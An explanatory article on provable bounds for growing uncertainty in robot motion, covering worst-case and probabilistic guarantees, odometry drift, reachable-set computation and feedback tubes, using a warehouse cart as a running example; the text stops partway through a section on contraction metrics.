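# How provable bounds on growing uncertainty keep robots safe, and why they fail in open environments

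## What a robot safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A robot safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a robot will stay out of danger for a stated time, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Such proofs draw on statistics and control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling physical systems. Engineers want them because no robot moves exactly as its software predicts. Wheels slip, floors slope, sensors give wrong readings, and the gap between the predicted and actual positions tends to widen until something corrects it. An uncertainty-growth bound is a proved upper limit on that gap after a given time. If the limit is smaller than the distance to the nearest hazard, the robot is safe, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

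### A cart in an aisle

Take a cart that drives down a warehouse aisle with 30 cm of clearance on each side. Its computer sends a new command every 0.1 seconds, and each of these steps adds about 1 cm of position error. The cart's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. Its motion model is a rule for computing the next state from the present state and the command. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, use what is essentially the standard form:

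x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the command and f is the predicted motion. The last term, w(t), is the disturbance, which includes anything that pushes the cart off its predicted motion in that step, such as slip or errors in f. Without w, the formula gives the nominal trajectory, the path the cart would follow if the model were exact and nothing disturbed it. An uncertainty-growth bound limits the distance between the true trajectory and the nominal one.

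To prove anything, an engineer must assume a disturbance bound, which gives either the largest size of w, written w̄, or its spread, written σ. For the cart, w̄ is 1 cm per step. The safe set contains the states that count as safe, here every position within 30 cm of the centre line. The reachable set contains every state the cart could be in at a given time under the assumed disturbances. The horizon is how long the guarantee holds.

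Suppose the cart starts on the centre line and its errors add up without correction. After 20 steps the reachable set extends 20 cm to either side of the nominal trajectory, which is still inside the aisle, so the cart has a guarantee with a horizon of two seconds. The proof must cover every step within that horizon. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between reaching a set of states at exactly the end of the horizon and reaching it at any moment within the horizon. Safety requires considering any moment, because a cart that is centred at step 20 could still have hit a rack at step 12.

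### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Under a worst-case guarantee, the state stays in the safe set at every step up to the horizon, for every sequence of disturbances within the bound. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the state stays in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. If δ is 0.001 for a trip down the aisle, the robot may hit a rack on at most one trip in a thousand, on average.

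Bansal and colleagues model the worst case as a game between two players. One steers the robot away from danger, and the other chooses the disturbance and can adapt it to the steering at every instant. A slippery floor doesn't really react to the steering, but the proof has to cover every disturbance the bound allows, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen steering.

Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, has no largest value, so the reachable set can be the whole of space, in which case a worst-case guarantee rules nothing out. Liu and colleagues point out that even when noise has a largest value, the worst case is extremely improbable. The cart drifts the full 20 cm to the left only if it slips left by the maximum amount 20 times in a row. If every slip were full size and equally likely to go left or right, that would happen about once in a million tries.

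A failure probability means little without a stated period or task. Liu and colleagues define their probabilistic reachable set for a single time t, which is a weaker guarantee than safety over a whole trip. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proving that a system is safe in all scenarios from proving that its failure rate is below a threshold. It cites thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in ten thousand per item for robots that handle objects. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) limits the total risk of collision over the robot's lifetime. It also requires the limit to hold under every sequence of observations, because a looser definition would allow behaviour that "cheats" it.

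### The premises

Both forms are theorems that the robot stays safe if certain premises hold. If a premise fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that robot. Five premises recur.

The motion model must be correct. For the cart, f must describe how the vehicle moves with its current load on the current floor. Good performance so far is weak evidence that it does, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning and control in physical machines, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A cart that has followed its path closely on dry concrete may still brake differently on a wet ramp than the model predicts.

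The disturbance bound must also be valid. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that worst-case guarantees depend on this bound being specified properly. The designer usually specifies it, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) makes explicit for reachability methods. If spilled oil lets the cart slip 3 cm per step, 20 steps can carry it 60 cm off course. The two-second guarantee then no longer holds, even though the proof is still correct.

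A proof also depends on state estimates that are accurate enough, because the computer uses the cart's measured position, while the distance to the rack depends on its real position. An estimate that is off by 5 cm uses up 5 of the 30 cm. Delay has a similar effect, because a reading that is half a second old gives the cart's position five steps ago and can miss another 5 cm of drift.

The fourth premise is that the safe set is complete, meaning it contains no dangerous states. The cart's safe set accounts for the racks, but if a worker leaves a ladder in the aisle, some positions in the set are no longer safe. Ravichandran and colleagues observe that conventional methods rely on an expert to write the safety specification from complete prior knowledge of the robot's surroundings.

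Finally, the robot needs enough control authority, meaning enough steering and braking power to do what the proof prescribes. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action which breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. A cart 2 cm from the rack and heading for it at full speed is still in the safe set as defined above, but no command can prevent a collision. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set that the robot can stay inside. The method in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) trims the safe set in stages until the robot's limited motors can keep it inside what remains. Bansal and colleagues start with the dangerous states and work backwards to every state from which the disturbance can force the robot into them despite the best steering. Commands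 must also arrive on time. *Physical AI* notes that guarantees for filters which solve an optimization problem at each step depend on timely answers and do not cover arbitrary failures of the solver.

An experiment in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) shows one premise failing while the others hold. A learned policy, a program that turns sensor readings directly into steering and speed, drove a simulated racing car. A safety filter checked each proposed action and overrode it when it would lead to danger. The filter used the simulator's own equations of motion and its friction coefficient of 1.05, so its model was correct. At that friction, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and never crashed with one. Borquez and Fisac then lowered the simulator's friction to 0.6 and left the filter unchanged. With a permissive filter,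 the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With a more cautious filter, it completed all 60 because the extra margin happened to be enough, but no proof covered those laps.

Borquez and Fisac call the assumptions behind a filter its operational design domain. They say a deployed system generally cannot tell when those assumptions stop holding.

### From pegs in holes to learned robots

Robotics researchers were proving worst-case guarantees of this kind in the early 1980s, for assembly work. Lozano-Perez, Mason and Taylor (1984), in *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, described a formal method for generating motion plans from the geometry of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control errors. Mason (1983), in *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions*, worked through a small case in which a robot must bring a point to the bottom of a hole. The point may start anywhere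 in a known region, and its actual direction of travel may differ from the commanded one by up to 15 degrees, so a robot that aims straight for the hole can miss.

The planner works backwards from the goal. For each possible final motion, it finds the region from which that motion reaches the goal whatever the error. It then treats that region as a new goal and repeats the process until some region covers every possible start. The resulting plan is to deliberately strike the surface on one side of the hole, then slide back until the point drops in. Mason proved that the procedure is correct and that it finds a solution whenever one with a bounded number of motions exists, but nobody had yet implemented it.

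Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, developed the geometry further, enclosing sensor errors in a ball and direction errors in a cone. The thesis assumed a perfect model of the environment's shape. In the closing chapter, Erdmann lists that assumption first among the topics for future work and concedes that, under arbitrary model uncertainty, "very little can be said" about where the robot will go.

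Three years later Donald (1987), in *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, addressed the problem under the name "model error". If the hole may be too narrow for the peg, no plan can guarantee insertion. Donald proposed plans that either succeed or fail recognizably. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of success, but it can be met in more environments. In one experiment, a robot had to mesh two gears when the orientation of one was unknown. The planner had it push the gears together and then spin one of them. If they stuck or lost contact, the robot reported failure.

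Another line of work asks how to keep a system inside a set of states indefinitely. It builds on a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces how the idea developed from there. The safe set is described by a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. For the cart, h could be the distance to the nearer rack. Under mild conditions on h, a system that starts in the set always stays there if and only if h is not decreasing at any point on the edge.

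In the 2000s researchers rediscovered this condition as a way to verify complex systems and named it the barrier certificate. The modern control barrier function extends the condition to the interior of the set by requiring the rate of change of h to be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In effect, the cart's maximum approach speed falls as it gets closer to the rack. A computer can check each command against this inequality and, if the command violates it, make the smallest change that satisfies it. Reachability analysis, the method of Bansal and colleagues, handles very general motion and disturbances, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

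Learned robots make the assumptions behind a safety guarantee harder to meet. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches since the 1990s, learning from human demonstrations and learning by trial and error, and a recent turn to large models that convert images and language into actions. Borquez and Fisac note that the competence of such a policy is tied to the kind of inputs it was trained on, and that its behaviour on other inputs is unspecified. A safety filter can still keep the robot safe whatever action the policy proposes, but only where the filter's own assumptions hold.

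### Noise and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise whose statistics are known, such as the cart's slips, which vary from step to step but whose spread has been measured. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model itself, as when f or the assumed spread is wrong.

Random slips to the left and right partly cancel over time, but a badly calibrated wheel that pulls the cart 1 cm to the left at every step puts it 20 cm off course after 20 steps, on every trip. The probabilistic bound of Liu and colleagues assumes noise that averages zero and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An engineer who treated the wheel's steady pull as such noise could calculate a tiny failure probability that is false.

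He and colleagues separate the two when they estimate a failure rate from simulation. They add three error terms to the rate observed in simulated runs: one for the finite number of runs, one for the difference between the simulated and the real robot, and one for the difference between the simulated and the real environment. More runs reduce only the first term, so a million simulated trips on a dry floor don't reduce the uncertainty about the risk on a wet floor.

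The disturbance bound can cover some unknowns. Erdmann suggested treating an error in the relative positions of two objects as extra uncertainty in the position sensor. Likewise, if the cart's load may be anything up to 200 kg, an engineer can raise w̄ to cover the worst load and accept a larger reachable set. This works when somebody knows what kind of error to expect and how large it can get.

### Restricted settings and open worlds

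A restricted setting is a place and task where people have described the robot's motion, its disturbances, the other agents and the hazards in advance, so they can check each of the five premises. In an open world, objects, people, conditions or hazards that no one described can appear, and at least one premise cannot be checked.

A fenced factory cell comes close to the restricted ideal. An arm repeats one task on known parts, and a locked gate keeps people out. Engineers can measure the arm's error over thousands of cycles, list everything within its reach and test its brakes. Billard and colleagues say that classic methods of control and state estimation, which were developed for structured industrial settings like this, work poorly outdoors and with the variety of objects in a typical home.

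Only some conditions on a mapped road can be known in advance. Surveyors can chart the lanes and kerbs, and a manufacturer can measure braking on wet and dry asphalt, but nobody can list everything other drivers will do or every object that will fall off a lorry. He et al. write that, to the best of their knowledge, no one can yet establish that an autonomous vehicle will never crash in real traffic.

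In a home, nearly every assumption is in doubt. Rugs and spills change the motion model, furniture moves, and children and pets move unpredictably. Even the safe set changes with circumstances. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a hallway that calls for different behaviour when it is crowded, empty or in use during an emergency.

They also list warehouses among the complex places where safety depends on context, so an industrial setting alone does not make the cart's aisle restricted. The aisle counts as restricted while the floor is dry, the loads are within the assumed range and people are kept out. If someone opens it to staff on foot, the cart and its proof do not change, but the proof's assumptions now have to cover whatever those people do.

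## How an error grows when nothing corrects it

The cart's two-second guarantee came from adding 20 slips of at most 1 cm each to get at most 20 cm. That works only if the error from each slip stays the same size, and on many robots it doesn't. A cart that points one degree away from the aisle's direction drifts further sideways at every step, even if it never slips again. A bound on the total error therefore requires knowing how large a new disturbance can be at each step and the factor by which a step can enlarge the existing error.

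### The worst case

That factor is the Lipschitz constant, L. Picture two copies of the cart in nearby states x and y, both receiving the same command u. L is a number that satisfies

‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of states and every command, where the double bars stand for distance. If L is 1, the copies never move further apart. If L is 1.05, one step can increase the distance between them by up to 5%.

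Now let one copy be the real cart and the other the nominal one, and write error(t) for the distance between them after t steps. The motion multiplies the existing error by at most L, and the disturbance adds at most w̄:

error(t+1) ≤ L · error(t) + w̄

If the cart starts exactly where it should, the error is at most w̄ after one step, w̄(1 + L) after two and w̄(1 + L + L²) after three. These terms form a geometric series, whose sum gives

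error(t) ≤ w̄ (L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, every term in the series equals 1, so the bound is w̄·t. An error in the starting state adds L^t times its own size to the bound.

With L = 1 and 1 cm of new error per step, the cart's bound reaches the 30 cm clearance after 30 steps, or three seconds. With L = 1.05, it gets there in 19 steps and grows to 26 m after 100. A 1 cm mistake in the starting position would add 1.3 m to that 26 m.

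An L of 1.05 is realistic. Suppose the cart moves at 1 m/s, and its state is its sideways position in metres and its heading in radians. It covers 10 cm per step, so a heading error of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) moves it 1 cm sideways each time. Such a step can multiply the combined error in position and heading by at most 1.05. This figure depends on how the engineer combines metres and radians into one distance. Counting each radian as ten metres lowers L to 1.005, but every heading disturbance then counts ten times as much.

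Many engineers describe motion in continuous time, with a differential equation, and for them the same bound is Grönwall's inequality. If the error never grows faster than c · error + w, then

error(t) ≤ exp(ct) · error(0) + (w/c)(exp(ct) − 1)

If L is 1.05 per tenth of a second, c is about 0.49 per second, so an uncorrected error can double every 1.4 seconds.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of c. The distance between two points on a turntable rotating at one radian per second never changes. But each point's velocity depends on its position with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and with c = 1, Grönwall's inequality allows the distance to grow by a factor of exp(2π), about 535, in a single turn. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) uses a sharper quantity, the matrix measure, which is the fastest rate at which two nearby trajectories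 can separate. For the turntable it is zero, which matches the constant distance. Good feedback can make it negative, and nearby trajectories then converge.

### Random slips

The worst case assumes that every slip pushes the same way. If the slips are random, average zero and do not depend on one another, they partly cancel, and squaring the error shows by how much. After one more step, the error consists of the old error, stretched by the motion, plus the new slip. Its square is the square of the stretched error, plus the square of the slip, plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because the new slip averages zero whatever the old error was. Write Ψ for the bound on the average squared error along one axis. Then

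Ψ(t+1) = L² · Ψ(t) + σ²

and, for a cart that starts exactly on its path,

Ψ(t) = σ² (L^(2t) − 1)/(L² − 1)

or σ²t when L is 1. Liu and colleagues prove this for nonlinear motion too, and allow L and σ to change from step to step. The square root of Ψ is the spread, in centimetres for the cart. The following table uses 1 cm per step for both w̄ and σ.

| | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case reaches 30 cm | 30 steps (3 s) | 19 steps (1.9 s) |
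| Random spread reaches 30 cm | 900 steps (90 s) | 47 steps (4.7 s) |
| Worst case after 100 steps | 1 m | 26 m |
| Random spread after 100 steps | 10 cm | 4.1 m |

With L = 1, random errors average out enough that the bound grows as √t instead of t, and the cart takes 30 times as long to use up its clearance. With L = 1.05, averaging helps much less, because both bounds eventually grow as L^t and the random one stays smaller by a factor of only about 6.4, however long the trip lasts.

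On a robot that amplifies errors, accuracy at the start matters far more than accuracy later on, because the motion keeps enlarging old slips. With L = 1.05, the first ten slips account for 62% of Ψ after 100 steps, compared with 10% when L = 1.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 30 cm, about a third of carts are more than 30 cm off at step 900, so the safe horizon is much shorter than 90 seconds. One common shortcut is to pick a size that random slips almost never exceed, treat it as w̄ and apply the worst-case bound. Liu and colleagues show that the result is valid but looser than necessary, since with L = 1 it grows in proportion to t instead of √t because the calculation ignores that random slips partly cancel.

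### Losing track of position

Errors in a robot's estimate of its own position accumulate in much the same way. Wheel odometry estimates position by counting wheel turns and adding up the movements. Each count is slightly off, and adding later counts doesn't correct earlier errors.

If a compass keeps the heading error small and independent from step to step, each step adds a fixed amount to the variance, which is the average squared error. This is the L = 1 case, and the spread grows as √t. Without a compass, the heading error is the sum of all the earlier turning errors. Suppose that at every step the cart turns by a random 0.01 radians that the wheel counts miss. A missed turn at the first of 100 steps tilts the 99 movements that follow, one at the second step tilts 98, and so on. The sum of the squares of these contributions grows as t³, so the spread grows as t^(3/2). Doubling the length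 of the trip therefore multiplies the spread by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for independent sideways slips. After 100 steps, or 10 m, the missed turns produce a sideways spread of about 57 cm, compared with 10 cm for sideways slips of 1 cm per step.

For the same cart, the general formula with L = 1.05 allows an error of more than 4 m. Liu and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because some systems multiply every error by the full factor at every step. In the cart, heading errors cause position errors but not the reverse, so the growth cannot compound. Using this fact makes the bound about seven times smaller.

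In work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Robust Stereo Ego-motion for Long Distance Navigation*, Olson, Matthies and colleagues found that position error grew faster than linearly in a system that estimated its own motion from a pair of cameras. They traced this to increasing heading errors, and later papers repeated the finding as a general rule. Knuth and Barooah (2013), in *Error growth in position estimation from noisy relative pose measurements*, proved that the rule fails in the long run, when both the average error and the variance grow at most in proportion to time. The t^(3/2) calculation assumes small heading errors. Once the heading estimate is worthless, each new movement is added to the position estimate in a practically random direction, so the movements tend to cancel.

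The slower growth becomes visible only after several hours, so it doesn't help a cart with 30 cm of clearance. Knuth and Barooah simulated a robot that drove in a straight line at 0.32 m/s for about five and a half hours, covering 6.4 km. At every step, heading errors shrank the average contribution of each movement by a further 13 parts in a million. By the end, according to their formula, the average position estimate was only about 3.5 km from the start.

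Some researchers object to quoting position error as a percentage of distance travelled, because the average error depends on how far the robot ends up from its starting point. If the robot circles a yard all day, the average error stays within a fixed limit, although the variance can keep growing.

Some tasks tolerate a lot of drift. *ERA* (2026) tested its robot system, which searches for objects in homes, in 1,000 simulated searches with uncorrected odometry noise. At the highest noise level, the position was off by an average of 0.96 m and the heading by 11.4 degrees by the end of a search, yet the system kept 95% of the success rate it had with exact positions. That result applies to finding objects, though, and in the cart's aisle an error of 0.96 m is more than three times the clearance.

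### Landmarks, satellites and teammates

A measurement of absolute position stops the growth. Suppose that each step adds a variance q to the cart's position estimate and that a position fix with variance r follows every step. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining such data, averages the estimate and the fix and gives more weight to the more accurate one. The variance falls with each fix and rises with the next step, until the two effects balance. Just after a fix, it settles at

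−q/2 + √(q²/4 + qr)

For the cart, q is 1 cm². If each fix has a spread of 10 cm, r is 100 cm² and the formula gives a variance of 9.5 cm², or a spread of about 3 cm. The estimate is about three times as accurate as any single fix because the filter also uses information from all the earlier ones. If the fixes stop, the variance grows again by 1 cm² per step.

Anastasios Mourikis and Stergios Roumeliotis derived formulas that use the accuracy of a robot's sensors to determine, for example, whether its position error will stay below 1 m for an hour. Before such results, designers had to run extensive simulations or trials to find out, according to UC Riverside's summary of the research, *Characterization of the Performance of Robot Localization*.

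Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2006), in *Performance Analysis of Multirobot Cooperative Localization*, considered a team of robots that measure their positions relative to one another. Each has a compass or something equivalent. For a robot on its own, the variance along each axis grows on average by

q = ½ [(σ_V · δt)² + (V · σ_φ · δt)²]

per step, where V is its speed, δt the length of a step, σ_V the spread of its speed measurements and σ_φ the spread of its heading measurements. For a small tracked robot that drives at 0.25 m/s with a compass accurate to three degrees, the formula gives a spread of about 18 cm after 200 seconds.

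If the robots share their measurements, the long-run growth rate is the same for all of them, and its bound q_T follows the rule for electrical resistors in parallel, 1/q_T = 1/q_1 + 1/q_2 + … + 1/q_N. The uncertainty of nine identical robots therefore grows at one ninth the rate of a single robot's. The rate does not depend on the number or accuracy of the robots' relative measurements. If the whole team has drifted a metre to the left, the distances between its members are still correct, so the robots cannot detect the shift by measuring one another. If one robot has a satellite receiver, the team can detect the shift, and the uncertainty of every robot stops growing.

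A simulation with nine robots matched these predictions. Uncertainty grew more slowly once the robots began to measure one another. When each robot could see only some of the others, the growth rate rose briefly, then returned to that lower rate. During a communication failure, only two robots could still measure each other, and UC Riverside reports that their uncertainty grew at exactly half the rate of the rest. When one robot received satellite position fixes with a spread of 5 cm, the uncertainty of all nine levelled off.

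The accompanying experiment used four Pioneer robots in an arena of about 2.5 by 4.5 m, with an overhead camera to record their true positions. The robots were nominally identical, but the errors in their speed readings ranged from 3.8% to 6.9%. When the robots shared measurements, the uncertainty of all four grew at the same rate, more slowly than that of the best robot on its own, and stayed below the predicted bound. The robot-to-robot measurements came from the camera's data with noise added, so the experiment tested the formulas under noise that matched their assumptions.

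A robot with no satellite signal can build its own map and locate itself on it, which roboticists call SLAM, for simultaneous localization and mapping. Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2006), in *Analytical Characterization of the Accuracy of SLAM without Absolute Orientation Measurements*, derived bounds for this case without assuming a compass. The variance of each landmark coordinate settles at or below the expression given above for the cart, with q and r now standing for limits on the odometry and landmark-measurement noise. Call that value m. With N landmarks that are all at least a distance d apart, the heading variance is at most

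4m / ((N − 1) · d²)

and the position variance is at most this number times the square of the greatest distance from the robot to a landmark. A few widely spaced landmarks can thus do the work of a compass.

In a test of the bounds, a Pioneer 3 robot wandered around an area of about 10 by 4 m and used four wall corners as landmarks. The standard deviations its filter computed were a third to a half of the bounds. The derivation assumes that the robot sees every landmark at every step, but the bounds still held when it detected them 94% of the time.

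All of these are limits on a variance, so like Ψ they do not exclude an occasional large error. They also rest on assumptions about the noise. The team formulas require a limit on the heading error, and Mourikis and Roumeliotis warn that without one, any filter of the type they use eventually diverges. Fifteen years later, *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) still assumed a small, known limit on heading variance in its analysis. *Navigation without localisation* (2017) proves that a robot repeating a route can keep its position error bounded by correcting only its heading, if the route has bends. On a straight stretch such as an aisle, the error along the direction of travel keeps growing.

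The errors in the fixes must also average zero. If someone moves a pallet that the cart uses as a landmark, every later fix is wrong by the same amount, and the filter settles on the wrong position while its estimated uncertainty stays small. Satellite fixes may not arrive at all. Knuth and Barooah note that the signal is missing or intermittent in places such as city streets between tall buildings, tunnels, building interiors and underwater locations.

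### Computing a reachable set

The bound error(t) ≤ w̄(L^t − 1)/(L − 1) describes a ball around the nominal state, and the true reachable set may fill only a small part of that ball. For most robots, the set can't be computed exactly because, as Liu and colleagues note, that would take infinitely many trajectories. Software instead computes a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The guarantee still holds, but the excess can make it useless. If the computed set touches a rack that the cart could never reach, the cart stops unnecessarily.

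Set propagation does this one step at a time. The software encloses all possible starting states in a simple shape, moves the shape through one step of the motion model, adds the disturbance, and encloses the result in a new shape of the same kind. The simplest shape is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. A box for ten variables takes only 20 numbers, so the calculation is fast.

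Boxes have a serious defect called the wrapping effect. If a square 2 cm across turns by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses it must be 2.8 cm across, larger by a factor of √2. If that box turns by 45 degrees and is enclosed in another upright box, the width grows to 4 cm. After ten such steps the factor is (√2)^10, or 32, and the box is 64 cm across, wider than the 60 cm that the cart's aisle offers with 30 cm on each side. No disturbance has acted and the real set of states is still 2 cm across, so all the growth comes from the corners that each new box adds.

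Taking shorter steps makes the box grow more. If the software divides the 45-degree turn into ten turns of 4.5 degrees and encloses the result in a new box each time, the box grows by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for a single turn. For a full turn, the factor approaches 535 as the steps get smaller. Grönwall's inequality gave the same number for the turntable, because both calculations treat rotation as growth.

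A ball does not have this problem, because it looks the same after any rotation. But the Lipschitz bound expands a ball in every direction by the largest stretch in any direction, which is how the cart's 58 cm of spread became a bound of 4 m.

Zonotopes avoid both faults in many cases. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of line segments, and it contains every point reachable by starting at the centre and moving some way along each segment. A parallelogram is a zonotope with two segments. The software can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by rotating or stretching its segments, and it adds a disturbance by appending new segments to the list. If each step adds two segments, 100 steps add 200, so the software has to replace the short ones with a box every so often, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

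The motion of real robots is usually nonlinear. The cart's sideways movement, for example, depends on the sine of its heading, and the sine bends a zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope. The usual remedy is to approximate the curve with a straight line near the centre of the set and treat the largest possible error as an extra disturbance. This works well while the set is small. As the set grows, the line fits less well and the extra disturbance grows, so a set that is already too large tends to get larger. Liu and colleagues consider set propagation efficient, but say it either works only for special kinds of system or tends to produce sets that are far too large.

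### Solving the worst case on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids enclosing shapes altogether. It treats safety as the game between steering and disturbance that Bansal and colleagues describe, and it computes the outcome of that game separately for each state. Let h(x) again be the distance from state x to the nearest rack. Let V_k(x) be the smallest distance that will occur over the next k steps if the steering is as good as possible and the disturbance as bad as possible. With no steps left, V_0(x) = h(x). Each further step follows from the one before:

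V_{k+1}(x) = min { h(x), max_u min_w V_k(f(x, u) + w) }

For every state, the computer tries each steering command u, finds the most harmful disturbance w, and keeps the command with the best worst-case outcome. It then takes the smaller of that outcome and the present distance h(x), because the robot must be safe at every step. The result is V_k, and any state where it is positive is safe for k steps under any disturbance within the bound.

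Suppose the cart can steer back 0.4 cm in each step while the disturbance pushes it by up to 1 cm. Once the cart is off centre, it drifts at most another 0.6 cm per step, and its horizon rises from 30 steps to nearly 50. A formula based only on L and w̄ doesn't include this gain, because it treats the commands as fixed.

The difficulty is the number of states. A computer can't store V_k for infinitely many states, so it stores values on a grid and interpolates between the points. With 50 points per state variable, sideways position and heading together need 2,500 points. Adding position along the aisle and speed raises that to about six million. Six variables need about 1.6 × 10^10 points, or some 60 gigabytes per table at four bytes per number. A drone commonly has twelve variables, which would need 2.4 × 10^20 points. Two carts that might collide need a joint grid with twice as many variables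 as one cart.

Even 50 points across the cart's 60 cm lie about 1.2 cm apart, which is more than the disturbance in one step. The guarantee applies to the exact V_k, so a strict proof must also bound the error from the grid.

Faster methods give up part of this guarantee. Jafarpour and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, first compute a reachable set for the robot without noise, using a fast method such as boxes or Lipschitz balls, and then widen it by a margin for the noise. The computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the method can handle unbounded noise. But the robot stays in the set only with a stated probability, and if wrapping makes the noise-free set too large, the final set is too large too.

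Another option is to simulate many trajectories and draw a set around them. This needs only a simulator, but Jafarpour and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a reasonable bound can grow exponentially. Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate V_k, so they don't have to store a grid. But the network may be wrong at states its training did not cover, so a positive output no longer proves safety unless someone separately verifies how large the network's error can be.

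## How feedback keeps the error inside a tube

Without correction, the cart can use up its 30 cm of clearance in three seconds. Suppose it now measures its offset from the centre line at every step and moves back by a tenth of it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume its wheels can also roll sideways, so it doesn't have to turn first. Two copies of this cart that start 10 cm apart are 9 cm apart after one step, 8.1 cm after two and less than 5 cm after seven. Feedback has lowered L from 1 to 0.9. L now describes a whole step, including the command each copy computes from its own position.

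The worst-case error follows the same rule as before, but with L below 1 the solution stays finite:

error(t) ≤ L^t · error(0) + w̄ (1 − L^t)/(1 − L)

Any starting error dies out, and the bound settles at w̄/(1 − L), which is 10 cm for the cart. At 10 cm from the centre line, the feedback removes 1 cm per step, as much as the worst slip adds. For random slips, the spread settles at σ/√(1 − L²), or 2.3 cm.

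The worst-case guarantee therefore no longer needs a time limit. If the premises hold, a cart that enters the aisle within 10 cm of the centre line stays within 10 cm, however long the aisle is. The random figure is weaker because it gives only the spread at a single moment. Bell-curve slips have no largest size, so a cart that drives for long enough will eventually stray beyond any fixed limit.

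A tube is a region around the nominal trajectory in which the true trajectory provably stays. The cart's tube has a radius of 10 cm. A wider tube of radius r also works if the feedback at its edge outweighs the largest slip, which requires

w̄ ≤ (1 − L) · r

With r equal to the full 30 cm, the cart can cope with slips of up to 3 cm per step. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proves a continuous-time version of this condition, in which the disturbance must not exceed the convergence rate times the radius.

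### Contraction

Control theorists call a system contracting when feedback pulls any two neighbouring trajectories together, whichever path the robot is following. An engineer can therefore prove contraction once, before knowing where the obstacles will be, and reuse the result for every path.

Much depends on how the engineer measures distance. A cart with ordinary steered wheels has to turn before it can move sideways. Let y be its sideways offset in centimetres and θ its heading in radians. At 1 m/s it covers 10 cm per step, so for small angles y changes by 10θ. Suppose the steering changes θ by −0.002y − 0.3θ in the same step. If the cart is on the centre line but points slightly to the left, its offset grows during the next step even though the steering is already correcting the heading. The offset on its own therefore doesn't contract, but two combinations of offset and heading do:

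- 2y + 100θ shrinks to 0.9 of its previous value at each step.
- y + 100θ shrinks to 0.8 of its previous value at each step.

We define the distance between two carts as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in these two quantities. Each step reduces that distance to at most 0.9 times its previous value.

A contraction metric generalizes this. It is a matrix M(x) that assigns the length √(δᵀM(x)δ) to a small difference δ between two states. A robot contracts with factor L if, at every state x,

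Aᵀ M(x⁺) A ≼ L² M(x)

Here x⁺ is the next state, and A contains the partial derivatives of one step of motion with feedback included. The symbol ≼ means that the squared length of any difference δ under the left-hand matrix is at most its squared length under the right-hand one. If M varies from state to state, the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, like the shortest route over hilly ground.

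Converting this distance back into centimetres can make the bound much looser. For the steered cart, a sideways slip of 1 cm has a length of about 2.2, so the tube has a radius of 22 in the new measure, and it includes sideways offsets of up to 32 cm. Adding up the effects of all slips directly shows that the cart never strays more than 15 cm. With this metric, an engineer would fail to prove that the aisle is safe, even though it is. (The cart with sideways wheels avoids the problem, and the figures below refer to that cart.)

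The choice of metric thus matters as much as the choice of feedback, and Singh and Majumdar, in *Robust Online Motion Planning via Contraction Theory and Convex Optimization*, design the two together. They use a control contraction metric, for which suitable feedback is guaranteed to exist. The robot's own motion must already reduce distances in directions that the motors cannot influence directly, while feedback can reduce them in all other directions. A computer searches for a matrix that defines such a metric at each of several convergence rates, then keeps the matrix that gives the smallest bound on the tube's width.

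They tried this on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each search took about a minute. The best rate of convergence, λ, was 0.83 per second. In continuous time the radius of the tube is proportional to w̄/λ, the counterpart of w̄/(1 − L). For a crosswind that accelerates the drone by up to 0.1 m/s², the tube's cross-section was a 76 by 44 cm ellipse. The drone was 50 cm across.

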